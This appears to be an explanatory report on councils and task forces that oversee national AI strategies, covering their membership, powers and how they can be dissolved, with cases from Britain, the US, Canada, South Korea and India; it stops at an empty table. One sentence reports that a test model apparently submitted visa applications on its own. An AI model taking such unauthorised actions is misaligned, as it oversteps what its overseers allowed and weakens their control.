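# Multi-stakeholder bodies that oversee national AI safety strategies: who sits on them and what power they have

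## What these bodies are and what they oversee

A national AI strategy is a government's public plan for artificial intelligence, including its goals, spending, planned laws and the departments that will do the work. Governments commonly set up councils, committees and task forces to advise on these plans or run them, and many of these groups include people from outside government. A multi-stakeholder body is a standing or temporary group with members from at least two of these: government, research, industry, civil society and affected groups. Affected groups are people who bear the effects of AI systems or AI policy without building, selling or regulating them, such as job applicants whose letters a program sorts. Most multi-stakeholder bodies in AI are advisory, meaning their conclusions are not binding.

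### What a strategy contains

Early strategies were largely plans for building an industry. In *A Framework for Developing a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019), the World Economic Forum studied the plans of Canada, France, India, the United States and others, and advised governments to set targets in four areas: capacity (skilled people and digital infrastructure), investment, adoption and regulation. It had "enabling" regulation in mind, such as privacy and ethical standards for the use of data.

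Newer strategies also tend to include a section on safety, which usually covers model testing, incident reporting, research funding, standards and emergency planning.

Model testing means that government staff or outside specialists probe an advanced system for dangerous abilities. According to *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, a summary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, a centre at the US Department of Commerce leads this work under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, together with agencies that deal with cyber attacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats. Several other countries have an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, though some now use "security" in the name. Canada's government promised its own institute $50 million, partly for testing, in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence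 Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, June 2026). LawAI, a legal research group that welcomed the American testing plans, says the science of evaluating AI systems is still in its infancy, so councils that oversee model testing are overseeing methods that specialists have not yet agreed on.

Incident reporting lets governments learn when something has gone wrong. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for developers who are quick to report incidents (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). His government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours, and would bring data centres and managed IT providers under its rules. This requirement would not cover AI model failures that don't involve an attack on a computer system. Canada's government says incident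 reporting helps people judge which systems are safe, but none of the six actions it lists under that heading sets up a reporting scheme.

The most targeted example of research funding is a programme planned by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as covering interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), control and robustness. Canada will keep funding the AI work of its national standards council and will create a certificate for trustworthy AI products. Emergency planning covers response protocols and exercises, which under the US plan should prepare public agencies and companies for AI failures.

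### Safety among other aims

Most of these bodies advise on a general AI strategy that also promotes adoption and growth, and very few oversee a strategy devoted to safety. In the Canadian plan, for example, protection is one of six pillars, and it covers privacy law, deepfakes, children's safety online and election interference as well as advanced AI models. The government aims to raise business adoption from 12 to 60 percent by 2034, help create up to 250,000 jobs through AI adoption by 2031, and increase GDP by 3 percent, but its list of intended outcomes has no comparable figure for safety. It set aside $50 million for the safety institute, the same amount as for a programme to help artists and other creators use AI. An adviser who reviews progress on this plan can hold a minister to the adoption figure, but can check safety only against a budget line and a list of intentions.

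Other countries mix their aims in a similar way. According to the OECD's summary, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for a master plan, a national committee, a safety institute and support for the AI industry. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that the present committee used its first full meeting to discuss an action plan, a national computing centre, its own procedures and the detailed rules under the Act. Of these, only the detailed rules come close to being about safety. The committee's vice chair, Bae Kyung-hoon, has measured its work by progress towards becoming one of the top three countries in AI, according to the Korean news site DigitalToday. India's government is more direct about its priorities. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) puts "innovation over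 restraint", though it also recommends a safety institute.

Canada has one of the few bodies that deal only with AI risk. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the sole mandate of the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group is to advise on those risks. The group sits alongside an older advisory council concerned with growth and Canadian values. Since October 2026, Canada has also had a National Council, whose remit covers adoption, national champions and infrastructure as well as safety, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's release *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

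Canada's government makes a reasonable case for pursuing safety and adoption together. It argues that people will not use systems they think are dangerous, so protecting them speeds up adoption, and it cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. This argument works well for dangers that users can see, such as scams or a chatbot that harms children, but less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A firm that uses such a model for its invoices never encounters that danger, so a country could reach 60 percent adoption without reducing the risk. For hazards like this, someone on the body has to argue for safety regardless of its effect on adoption.

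### From strategy councils to prime ministers' offices

Canada published the first national strategy in 2017, a $125 million programme led by the research organisation CIFAR and aimed mainly at training researchers and building up three research centres. Finland, France, India, Japan and China had their own plans by 2019. The European Union launched a Coordinated Plan in 2018 and revised it in 2021 to aim for €20 billion a year in combined investment, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*. New Zealand, the last OECD member without a strategy, had published one by October 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page. The early councils had similar aims to the early plans. Britain's AI Council existed to support the growth of AI and promote its use, and one of its three main areas of work included "tackling negative perceptions" of the technology, according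 to the UK government's *AI Council* page. It last met on 21 June 2023. Britain founded its safety institute the same year, and South Korea and Canada founded theirs in November 2024. Heads of government then began to take charge of AI themselves. South Korea's President Yoon Suk-yeol chaired a new National AI Committee from September 2024. A year later his successor, Lee Jae Myung, replaced it by decree with a committee that he chaired himself, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735*. In July 2026 Britain's prime minister, Burnham, launched an AI Taskforce at the centre of government and announced that it would also take over responsibility for the safety institute. In November he added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. Funding has not kept pace everywhere. The British institute's US counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the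 British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Four kinds of body

It helps to sort these bodies by what they are for.

An expert panel supplies knowledge. Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* describes one such panel, India's Technology and Policy Expert Committee, as a standing advisory body. Its members come from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). They brief a group of ministries on policy design, regulation and international talks.

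A stakeholder forum supplies the views of the people a policy affects, so someone who knows little about machine learning may be the right choice for one, though an odd choice for an expert panel. Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture has 14 members from industry, academia, Indigenous governance and civil society, including people from associations of music publishers and media producers, according to *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture*, a report on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. A separate Canadian council on AI and labour first met on 5 October 2026, according to Karadeglija (2026), *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*.

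An inter-ministry task force keeps departments from working against each other. India's AI Governance and Economic Group, which the electronics ministry announced on 13 April 2026, is the country's first formal top-level body of this kind, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Indian government calls it the "central institutional mechanism" for AI governance policy in Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*. A group made up only of ministries is not a multi-stakeholder body, since everyone in it works for the government. In India, people from outside government sit on the expert committee, which does not make the decisions itself.

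A steering committee can direct a plan by setting priorities or by approving work or funding. South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee is the clearest example. MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025), a regulatory news service's summary of the official statement, describes it as the highest body to "review, coordinate and decide" AI policy, chaired by the President and with 13 ministers and ministerial officials among its many members. The Asia Business Daily's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force* reported that the committee's predecessor had 30 private-sector experts and 10 members of ministerial rank. Private members of such a committee are much closer to the decision than an Indian expert is, but this doesn't guarantee them much influence.

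A body's name is a poor guide to what it is or what it oversees. Canada's AI Strategy Task Force was a temporary expert panel of 28 people, which finished its work once the government had its strategy. Britain's AI Taskforce is a unit inside government with a remit to improve public services and promote growth. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes the unit's purpose as "the direction and implementation" of the AI strategy.

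### Why governments bring outsiders in

Governments have three reasons to let outsiders in: knowledge, consent and scrutiny.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold much of the information officials need about advanced AI. Two days before his November statement, Prime Minister Burnham telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research, even though his own office contains one of the world's best-regarded testing institutes.

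Consent matters because people more readily accept decisions they helped make. Canada's culture council grew out of a national summit where participants stressed that their sector should help decide how AI is used. The wider public is divided on AI. According to the Canadian strategy, 34 percent of Canadians think it is good for society and 36 percent think it is harmful.

Outsiders can also tell a minister that a plan is bad without risking a civil service career. The UK Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025) lists "constructive challenge and scrutiny" among the panel's goals, alongside expert advice. The panel has an independent chair and 14 external members, and its terms of reference call for views from the public sector, industry, academia and civil society. Ministers and senior officials attend the meetings, so critics are heard and must make their criticisms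 face to face.

These reasons conflict, as the membership of Britain's old AI Council illustrates. One member was Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind. Suppose the council had discussed whether companies should have to submit new models to outside tests before release. Ibrahim would have known better than almost any other member which tests were practical and what they would cost, but her employer would have been among the companies paying for them. Council members sat as individuals and did not formally represent their organisations, but their employers still paid them. Even when everyone acts in good faith, the best-informed member may be the least impartial, and a professor with nothing at stake may have to guess at the facts.

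Economists and political scientists call a person who wants a job done a principal, and the person who does it for them an agent. When a homeowner hires a roofer, the homeowner is the principal and wants a roof that lasts thirty years, while the roofer is the agent and wants to finish by Friday. In AI policy, the public relies on ministers, who rely on a committee, whose members may have employers of their own. At each step, the agent may want something a little different from what the principal wants.

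Asymmetric information means that one party knows facts that matter to a decision and the others cannot check them. For example, the seller of a house knows that the cellar floods every winter, but a buyer who views it in July sees no sign of this. A developer that has run private tests on its own model has the same advantage over a committee that asks how safe the model is.

Capture happens when a public body's decisions gradually shift towards the interests of those it oversees. For example, a food inspector who has visited the same restaurants for fifteen years, learned the trade from their chefs and hopes to manage one of them can start to excuse a dirty kitchen as a busy one, even if no one has offered a bribe. An AI committee that gets most of its technical knowledge from a few companies runs the same risk.

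How well a body copes with all this depends on whether it can decide, recommend or only meet, who sits on it and who picked them, and how it reaches decisions when its members disagree. It also depends on what the body can find out for itself and what it must take on trust from the companies, and on what its members want for the public and for their employers.

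## What powers a body can hold, and who can end it

A body's power depends on what happens to its conclusions and on how hard it is to shut down.

### A ladder of authority

Consultation, where government asks a group for its view, gives a body the least power. In October 2026 President Trump said that his new AI task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Officials hear from groups like these but choose the questions and the timing. If an official asks how hospitals can adopt AI faster, a patients' group worried about misdiagnosis has to answer a question it would not have chosen.

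A body that can advise on its own initiative chooses its own subjects, as Britain's AI Council could. Under the UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference*, the council agreed its own annual priorities, with advice from the Office for AI, the government unit that also ran its secretariat. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap that called for a national AI strategy, and the government published a strategy that September. A council with this power can raise a hazard that ministers would rather avoid, though they can still ignore it.

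A duty to respond removes that freedom by legally requiring government to answer advice in public and give reasons where it departs from it. For example, if a council recommends that developers submit new models to outside testers before release, a minister who disagrees must explain why in writing, and the testers can then assess the explanation. The AI Council had a weak form of this. Its terms of reference promised that departments would respond to any recommendation at the next meeting, normally within three months. But that promise had no legal force, and departments owed their response to the council, whereas a statutory duty usually requires a response to Parliament.

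A body with the power of approval can stop a plan altogether. In American hospitals, for example, a review board must approve most federally funded trials on patients before they start, and the board must include at least one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution. Researchers design their trials with the board in mind, so it seldom needs to refuse one outright. A council that could veto a national AI strategy could keep a bad testing plan out of it, but could not make anyone write a good one. Any companies on the council would also share in the veto.

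The most powerful bodies control money or rules directly. If a council allocated the $50 million that Canada has promised its safety institute, it could decide how much to spend on tests for biological dangers. Governments rarely give outsiders this much control, and with good reason, since voters can remove a minister who wastes public money but can't remove a professor. In AI, South Korea's presidential committee comes closest to giving outsiders such control, but its private experts sit alongside the President and his ministers.

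Influence doesn't always match formal power. A scientist the prime minister calls every week may have more influence on policy than a board with a statutory veto.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how this can happen in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the legal right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model, a person with formal authority can lack real authority when someone else knows more.

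In the model, a principal and an agent face several possible projects and can also do nothing. At least one project would be disastrous for both, so anyone who can't tell the projects apart is better off doing nothing. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her and the agent's favourite is worth αB to her, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. Each can put effort into studying the projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e.

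Suppose the principal has formal authority. If her study succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If it fails but the agent's succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than the nothing she would otherwise get. If both fail, nothing happens. Before the cost of her effort, she can therefore expect:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

Suppose the principal is a minister and the agent is a group of AI companies, with B set at 100 and α at 0.6. Because her staff is small, the minister has only a 20 percent chance of understanding the options, while the companies have a 90 percent chance. She then decides on her own knowledge 20 percent of the time, approves the companies' proposal 72 percent of the time and does nothing the remaining 8 percent. Her expected benefit is 63.2. The companies get their favourite in 72 of every 92 decisions, or 78 percent, even though they have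 no legal power.

The minister could hire more experts, but Aghion and Tirole found that an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to study the options. Suppose she raises her own chance of finding the best option to 50 percent, and the companies let theirs slip to 60 percent in response. Her expected benefit rises to 68, but it would have reached 77 if the companies had kept up their effort. One reason a principal may give away formal authority is that an agent who will get to decide looks harder for a good project.

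In AI, this drawback probably matters more for some subjects than others. Frontier developers will study what their models can do even if a minister second-guesses them, because they want to sell the models. They have weaker commercial reasons to study hazards that their customers never encounter, so a company might well study these hazards less if it expects officials to do the work or overrule its findings.

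The model also assumes that the agent's preferred option is better for the principal than doing nothing. This is reasonable if companies propose a light testing regime where there was none before. It fails if they propose to release an AI model that would help people make weapons, which a minister should refuse. She may not know which case she is in, because she would need the companies' information to find out.

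If Aghion and Tirole are right, a legal veto gives little real authority to a council with no staff and no independent evidence, because the council will tend to approve what better-informed people propose. An advisory body that can produce its own evidence, as the UK's AI Security Institute does by testing models, may have more real authority than its legal position suggests.

### The US Super Intelligence Force

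The largest recent experiment with a high-level AI body is the US "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. The name follows an executive order of 29 September that directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter names three vice chairs: Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor. The vice president and the defence secretary are also members, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the Treasury secretary. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

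David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, also take part from outside government. Including an investor means the Force just about meets the definition of a multi-stakeholder body, but nearly everyone on it works for the President. Ruberry counts Sacks as part of the task force, while according to Hindustan Times, the charter lists both him and Rice as external participants. The distinction could matter legally because the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires advisory committees with outside members to hold open meetings and keep a balanced membership, and exempts committees made up wholly of federal employees.

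The White House did not publish the charter when it announced the Force, but *The Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* reported on a copy. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* describes the charter's contents, relaying an account by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The Force is to work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FTC to recommend changes in the law. It may consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Its report is to cover risks from AI, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation.

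*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, so the deadline is about 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The council will advise the Force, which will advise the President, but neither body can bind him.

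Its leaders have nonetheless sounded like regulators. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they told companies they would not put up with late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. But the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, and the charter treats a legal duty to notify as a question for study.

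Any enforcement power belongs to the members' own offices. The FTC can investigate companies and take them to court, with or without a task force. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force through a memorandum of 13 October, and its jobs include organising the department's civil and criminal enforcement and acting as its main contact with Clayton's group. A company might reasonably take a call from the Force seriously because of the other officials its members can contact. That is a form of real authority, although it depends on the people involved and on the President's continuing interest.

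The Force's meeting on 12 November showed the limits of this arrangement. Members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other essential services to report cyber attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A 2015 law provides some of the protection that businesses rely on when they share such information, but it was due to expire in December and only Congress can renew it.

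### The White House Accord and its critics

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed this one-page pledge on 29 September with executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the Accord's four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, a team that checks that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from the team and the auditor. The Accord is voluntary, but it says that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

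Trump has called the Accord "morally binding". Democratic Representative Lori Trahan said that the task force was no substitute for legislation and lacked a lasting strategy backed by authority from Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only good publicity. Their objection has substance, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise can't be fined for it, and the next president can drop the arrangement without anyone's approval. Several influential Republican senators did not know about the Force before Trump announced it, according to UA.News, so he had done little to secure the support in Congress that a permanent scheme would need.

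The administration's answer is that binding rules would do more harm than good. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. At the signing of the Accord, he and the executives argued that a light touch was the best way to balance safety with speed, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), and he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The argument has some merit because models change faster than statutes do. If Congress had written a rule in 2023, it might still require tests that nobody now considers useful.

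Clayton has made a more careful version of the case. He expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and he cites risk management at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he once chaired. But these examples support his critics at least as much as they support him. Banks listen when the Federal Reserve raises concerns about their risks because it can send in examiners and restrict what they do. The Force has no comparable power over AI companies, so its dialogue with them lacks that pressure.

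The Accord might gain some legal force another way, through American consumer protection law. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a developer that advertised an independent audit and never carried one out. It probably could not act over an honest audit that was too narrow to find anything.

The six companies put dates on their promises when they met members of the Force on 3 December. They agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing their controls by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day. This progress took about two months, much less time than most legislation. The arrangement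 is also close to what Aghion and Tirole would predict. The government chose the dates, while the companies, which know their own systems, will hire the auditors and write the internal standards. The companies will make most of these choices before the Force has to deliver its report.

Binding rules are developing outside the Accord. Crowell & Moring describe state laws on transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would adopt many of the Accord's principles. They also note that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards could create antitrust problems, and that private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

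### The UK's Climate Change Committee

British climate policy has the most developed example of a duty to respond. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent panel with a chair, five to eight other members, and its own staff. Ministers appoint the members and can give the committee guidance and some directions, but the Act bars them from dictating its advice.

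The committee advises on carbon budgets, each of which caps the country's total emissions over five years. It recommends a level and gives its reasons at least six months before the government's deadline. Ministers must take the advice into account and set the budget by 30 June of the twelfth year before the period begins, and Parliament has to approve it. If ministers set a different level, they must publish their reasons. In December 2020, the committee recommended a cap of 965 million tonnes for 2033 to 2037. Ministers adopted the figure, and it became law in June 2021.

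The committee then reports to Parliament by 30 June each year on whether the government is keeping to its budgets. The government must lay its reply before Parliament by 15 October, so ministers can't put off answering a critical report indefinitely.

Ministers sometimes reject the committee's advice. In its 2023 progress report, the committee said that no airport should expand until the UK had a nationwide framework for managing airport capacity. The government replied that autumn that it could meet its aviation targets without directly limiting growth in flights, relying instead on cleaner fuels and more efficient aircraft. In January 2025, a new government from a different party backed a third runway at Heathrow. The committee could not stop either government, but it did obtain a written reason in 2023, which anyone can now check against how much clean fuel airlines buy.

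The record on the budgets themselves is better. Ministers set each of the first six at or close to the level the committee recommended, and the country met the first three. UK emissions have fallen by about half since 1990. It's hard to say how much of this is due to the committee, because much of the fall came from closing coal power stations, which carbon prices and European pollution rules also encouraged. A recession and a pandemic also cut emissions.

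The duty did not make ministers adopt enough policies. Governments had answered the committee's reports every year, but in July 2024 it found credible plans for only about a third of the emission cuts needed to reach the country's 2030 target.

Courts supplied some of the missing pressure. In July 2022, in a case brought by campaign groups, the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy broke the Act, partly because the minister who approved it had not been told enough about how much each policy would contribute to the budgets. The groups could sue because the Act requires ministers to meet the budgets and prepare policies for that purpose, separately from the duty to answer the committee. They would have had fewer grounds to sue if the Act had only given the committee a right to an answer.

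This arrangement's measurable targets and timetable for replies would both be difficult to copy for AI. Carbon budgets are set in tonnes, so everyone can see when ministers miss one, but the safety parts of national AI strategies seldom contain targets. An AI council could still ask about things that can be counted, such as whether the government had tested every major model before release or how many days companies took to report an incident. A reply in October to a report from June is quick for climate policy, but developers can release several new models in that time, so advice about a particular model would need an answer within weeks.

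### Who can end a body

Most AI bodies exist because a minister or president wanted them, and they last as long as that support continues. Britain's AI Council had no statute, so closing it did not require Parliament to repeal anything. Two secretaries of state approved its terms of reference, invited its chair and, with the chair, invited the members for terms of up to three years. The council last met in June 2023, and the government said it would invite members to advise the science and technology department as individual experts. Individual advisers can still be useful to a minister, but they have no joint report to publish and no fellow members to back an unwelcome finding.

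Britain's next central AI body, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, was closer to the Prime Minister but less independent. It began in July 2026 with a press release. According to the UK government, its chair, Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to the Prime Minister, and the unit reports to the head of the civil service and the AI minister. Ministers modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, whose success they credit to its being empowered and clearly accountable to the Prime Minister. This design is good for getting things done but would be poor for telling a prime minister that his AI policy is dangerous, since he sets the unit's work and can abolish it.

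A new president can abruptly end a body, even one with powerful members. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an advisory board on the safe development of AI at President Biden's direction. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, as well as academics and politicians, TRT World reported. In November 2024 the board published a framework for using AI in critical infrastructure. On 20 January 2025 President Trump took office and revoked the order behind the board, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. A change of attorney general may also be enough to end a body. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced an AI task force under Pam Bondi, and by October her successor had merged it into his new one, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

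Because India has no AI statute, its government can likewise reorganize or disband the AI Governance and Economic Group and its expert committee on its own.

In 2025 South Korea's President Lee could replace his predecessor's committee by decree. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a national committee, so a future president would need the National Assembly to change the law to abolish it. The president could still choose different private members or stop attending its meetings.

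| Body | Legal basis | Who sets the agenda | Duty to respond | Who can dissolve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Council (to 2023) | Terms of reference approved by ministers | The council, with advice from officials | Promise of a reply at the next meeting; no legal duty | Ministers |
| UK AI Taskforce | Prime Minister's decision | Prime Minister and AI minister | None | Prime Minister |
| US Super Intelligence Force | President's announcement and a charter | President, through the charter | None | President |
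| US Homeland Security AI board (2024–25) | Executive order | Homeland Security secretary | None | President or secretary |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | Act of Congress | Congress sets the topics; the committee chooses among them | None | Congress |
| India's AI Governance and Economic Group | Government decision | Ministries | None | Government |
| South Korea's national AI committee | AI Basic Act and presidential decree | President, as chair | None needed for its own decisions | National Assembly; the President can reshape it |
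| UK Climate Change Committee | Climate Change Act 2008 | The Act, plus the committee's own reports | Yes, in public and by fixed dates | Parliament |

A statute makes a body harder to close, but not permanent. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the leader of Britain's Conservative Party, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if she won power. She would need a majority in Parliament and would have to defend the decision in open debate, which is much more than ministers had to do to end the AI Council.

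Governments can also keep a body in place but ignore its advice. Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to advise the President on AI, including the country's AI strategy. The commerce secretary appoints its members, so a secretary who disliked its advice could leave seats empty. The committee published its first report in 2023 and further recommendations in 2024, but the Act did not require anyone to respond to them. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force asked the President's science council, rather than the committee, for a study of AI risk.

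## Who gets a seat, and who chooses the members

Whoever picks a body's members can shape its advice before the first meeting. A minister who wants to hear that businesses are adopting AI too slowly can appoint twelve people who sell AI to businesses. She doesn't have to tell them what to recommend, and all twelve may sincerely believe the advice they give.

### The choices behind a membership

Members of a small body have time to discuss issues properly. In a three-hour meeting, each of the 13 members of Canada's National Council on AI could speak for nearly 14 minutes, while each of the 179 members of the European Union's Advisory Forum on AI would get about one minute. But a government that wants researchers, investors, technology executives and a security specialist on a 13-member body may have no seat left for a trade union or a disability group. A large body has room for both, though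 it has to do most of its work in subgroups. Few members can follow all of that work, so the officials who combine the subgroups' papers gain influence.

Some bodies reserve seats for particular groups. Britain's Low Pay Commission, which recommends the level of the minimum wage, has nine members: three with a background in business, three from trade unions and three independents. Reserved seats stop a minister from leaving out a group she finds difficult. But someone has to decide in advance which groups matter, and the list can become outdated. A government that designed an AI council in 2019 would probably not have reserved a seat for illustrators, who had little reason to worry about image generators at the time.

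Members also differ in whom they speak for. A personal-capacity seat goes to an individual for their own expertise. The holder of a constituency seat speaks for a group and answers to it, as a union official does when she represents nurses on a council and has to explain her votes to them. Canada's older Advisory Council on AI, which dates from 2019, has personal-capacity seats and ex officio seats, which people hold because of their jobs. The *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), bars individual members from representing their firms but allows ex officio members to put forward their organisation's opinions.

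Ireland's AI Advisory Council uses the personal-capacity model. The Irish government set it up in January 2024 under Patricia Scanlon, who founded a speech recognition company. Its members include Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises clients on AI at the firm William Fry. Members give independent advice as individuals, so they can change their minds during a discussion without consulting their employers, and Scannell can support a rule that his clients would dislike.

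Members of a council on the Irish model can't commit anyone else to a bargain. Suppose an economist on such a council accepts that AI will replace some clerical jobs in return for a promise of retraining. No clerk has agreed to this, so a union can still denounce the bargain, and clerks can't vote the economist out if she has misjudged what they would accept. This matters more when the council is deciding who should bear a burden than when it is answering a factual question, such as how often face recognition software misidentifies people.

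Governments recruit members by open call, by invitation or by asking groups to nominate their own. An open call can find people no minister has heard of, but it takes time and favours organisations with staff to write applications. Invitation is quick and can reach busy scientists who would never apply, but ministers and officials tend to invite people they already know. A group that nominates its own member may well choose someone the minister would have avoided.

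The length of a term affects how freely members speak. On Canada's older council, the minister appoints individual members for two years and can renew each appointment once. A member who wants a second term has a reason to avoid upsetting the minister. Longer terms weaken that incentive, but a technical expert who stops doing research can fall badly out of date in four years. Staggered terms, which end in different years, prevent a new government from replacing everyone when it takes office. Neither longer nor staggered terms help much if the person who appoints members can also dismiss them at any time.

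### Canada's 2025 task force

In September 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, invited experts to join an AI Strategy Task Force and help rewrite the national AI strategy in a 30-day "national sprint". The task force had 26 members at launch, according to BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada’s AI Task Force*, and 27 by October, when the Canadian Press reported on criticism of its membership. The official list, ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*, has 28 names.

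Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the group "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies" (Canadian Press, *New AI task force is skewed*, Castanet). She thought risks to culture, the environment and workers deserved more attention, and that few members specialised in social science or ethics. She also objected to members being told to consult their own networks, which she said sounded like "insider networking". A coalition of cultural organisations complained to members of parliament that it had no seat.

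The official list gives her some support. By first listed affiliation, 13 of the 28 members came from business, including a consultant and the head of an industry association. Eight came from universities, including one student, and seven from other organisations, such as a think tank and the First Nations Technology Council. Three of the other 15 members had close ties to business. Ajay Agrawal, a professor, founded a start-up programme that Sonia Sennik ran, and Dan Debow chaired Build Canada, a group that campaigns for economic growth. Counting these three as business members would raise the business total to 16, or 57 percent.

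The division of work was more lopsided than the membership. Ten people worked on adoption, commercialisation and investment, and four on safe systems and public trust. One of those four was the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models. A separate group of three worked on security, including Sam Ramadori of LawZero, a safety research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The final list includes a senior researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees, so Scassa's complaint that nobody on the task force was an expert on labour seems too strong.

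There is a decent case for the task force. Canada has plenty of AI researchers but ranked only 20th among OECD countries for AI adoption in 2023, according to a C.D. Howe Institute paper cited by the Canadian Press. If the problem is that companies don't use AI, the people who run them should know why. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, liked the urgency of the 30-day deadline, but he too noticed how heavily industry was represented and asked who would speak up for education and literacy. The minister's spokesperson said the members came from across the country and across sectors. When it announced the task force, the government noted that the public could also respond to a separate consultation and that the standing council set up in 2019 would keep advising (Government of Canada, 2025).

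The argument from urgency looks weaker in hindsight. Solomon expected to publish the strategy by the end of 2025, but the government launched it on 4 June 2026, about seven months after the sprint ended. An open call for members would have fitted easily into that time.

### Canada's National Council on AI

Prime Minister Mark Carney named the 13 members of his National Council on 2 October 2026. His official list gives only their names, so the affiliations below come from BetaKit and from BNN Bloomberg's *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026).

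The table classifies each member by current main job, or by last senior post if the reports list no current job. A member with both a university post and a business role counts as a researcher. The last column marks the doubtful cases.

| Member | Main affiliation | Group | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
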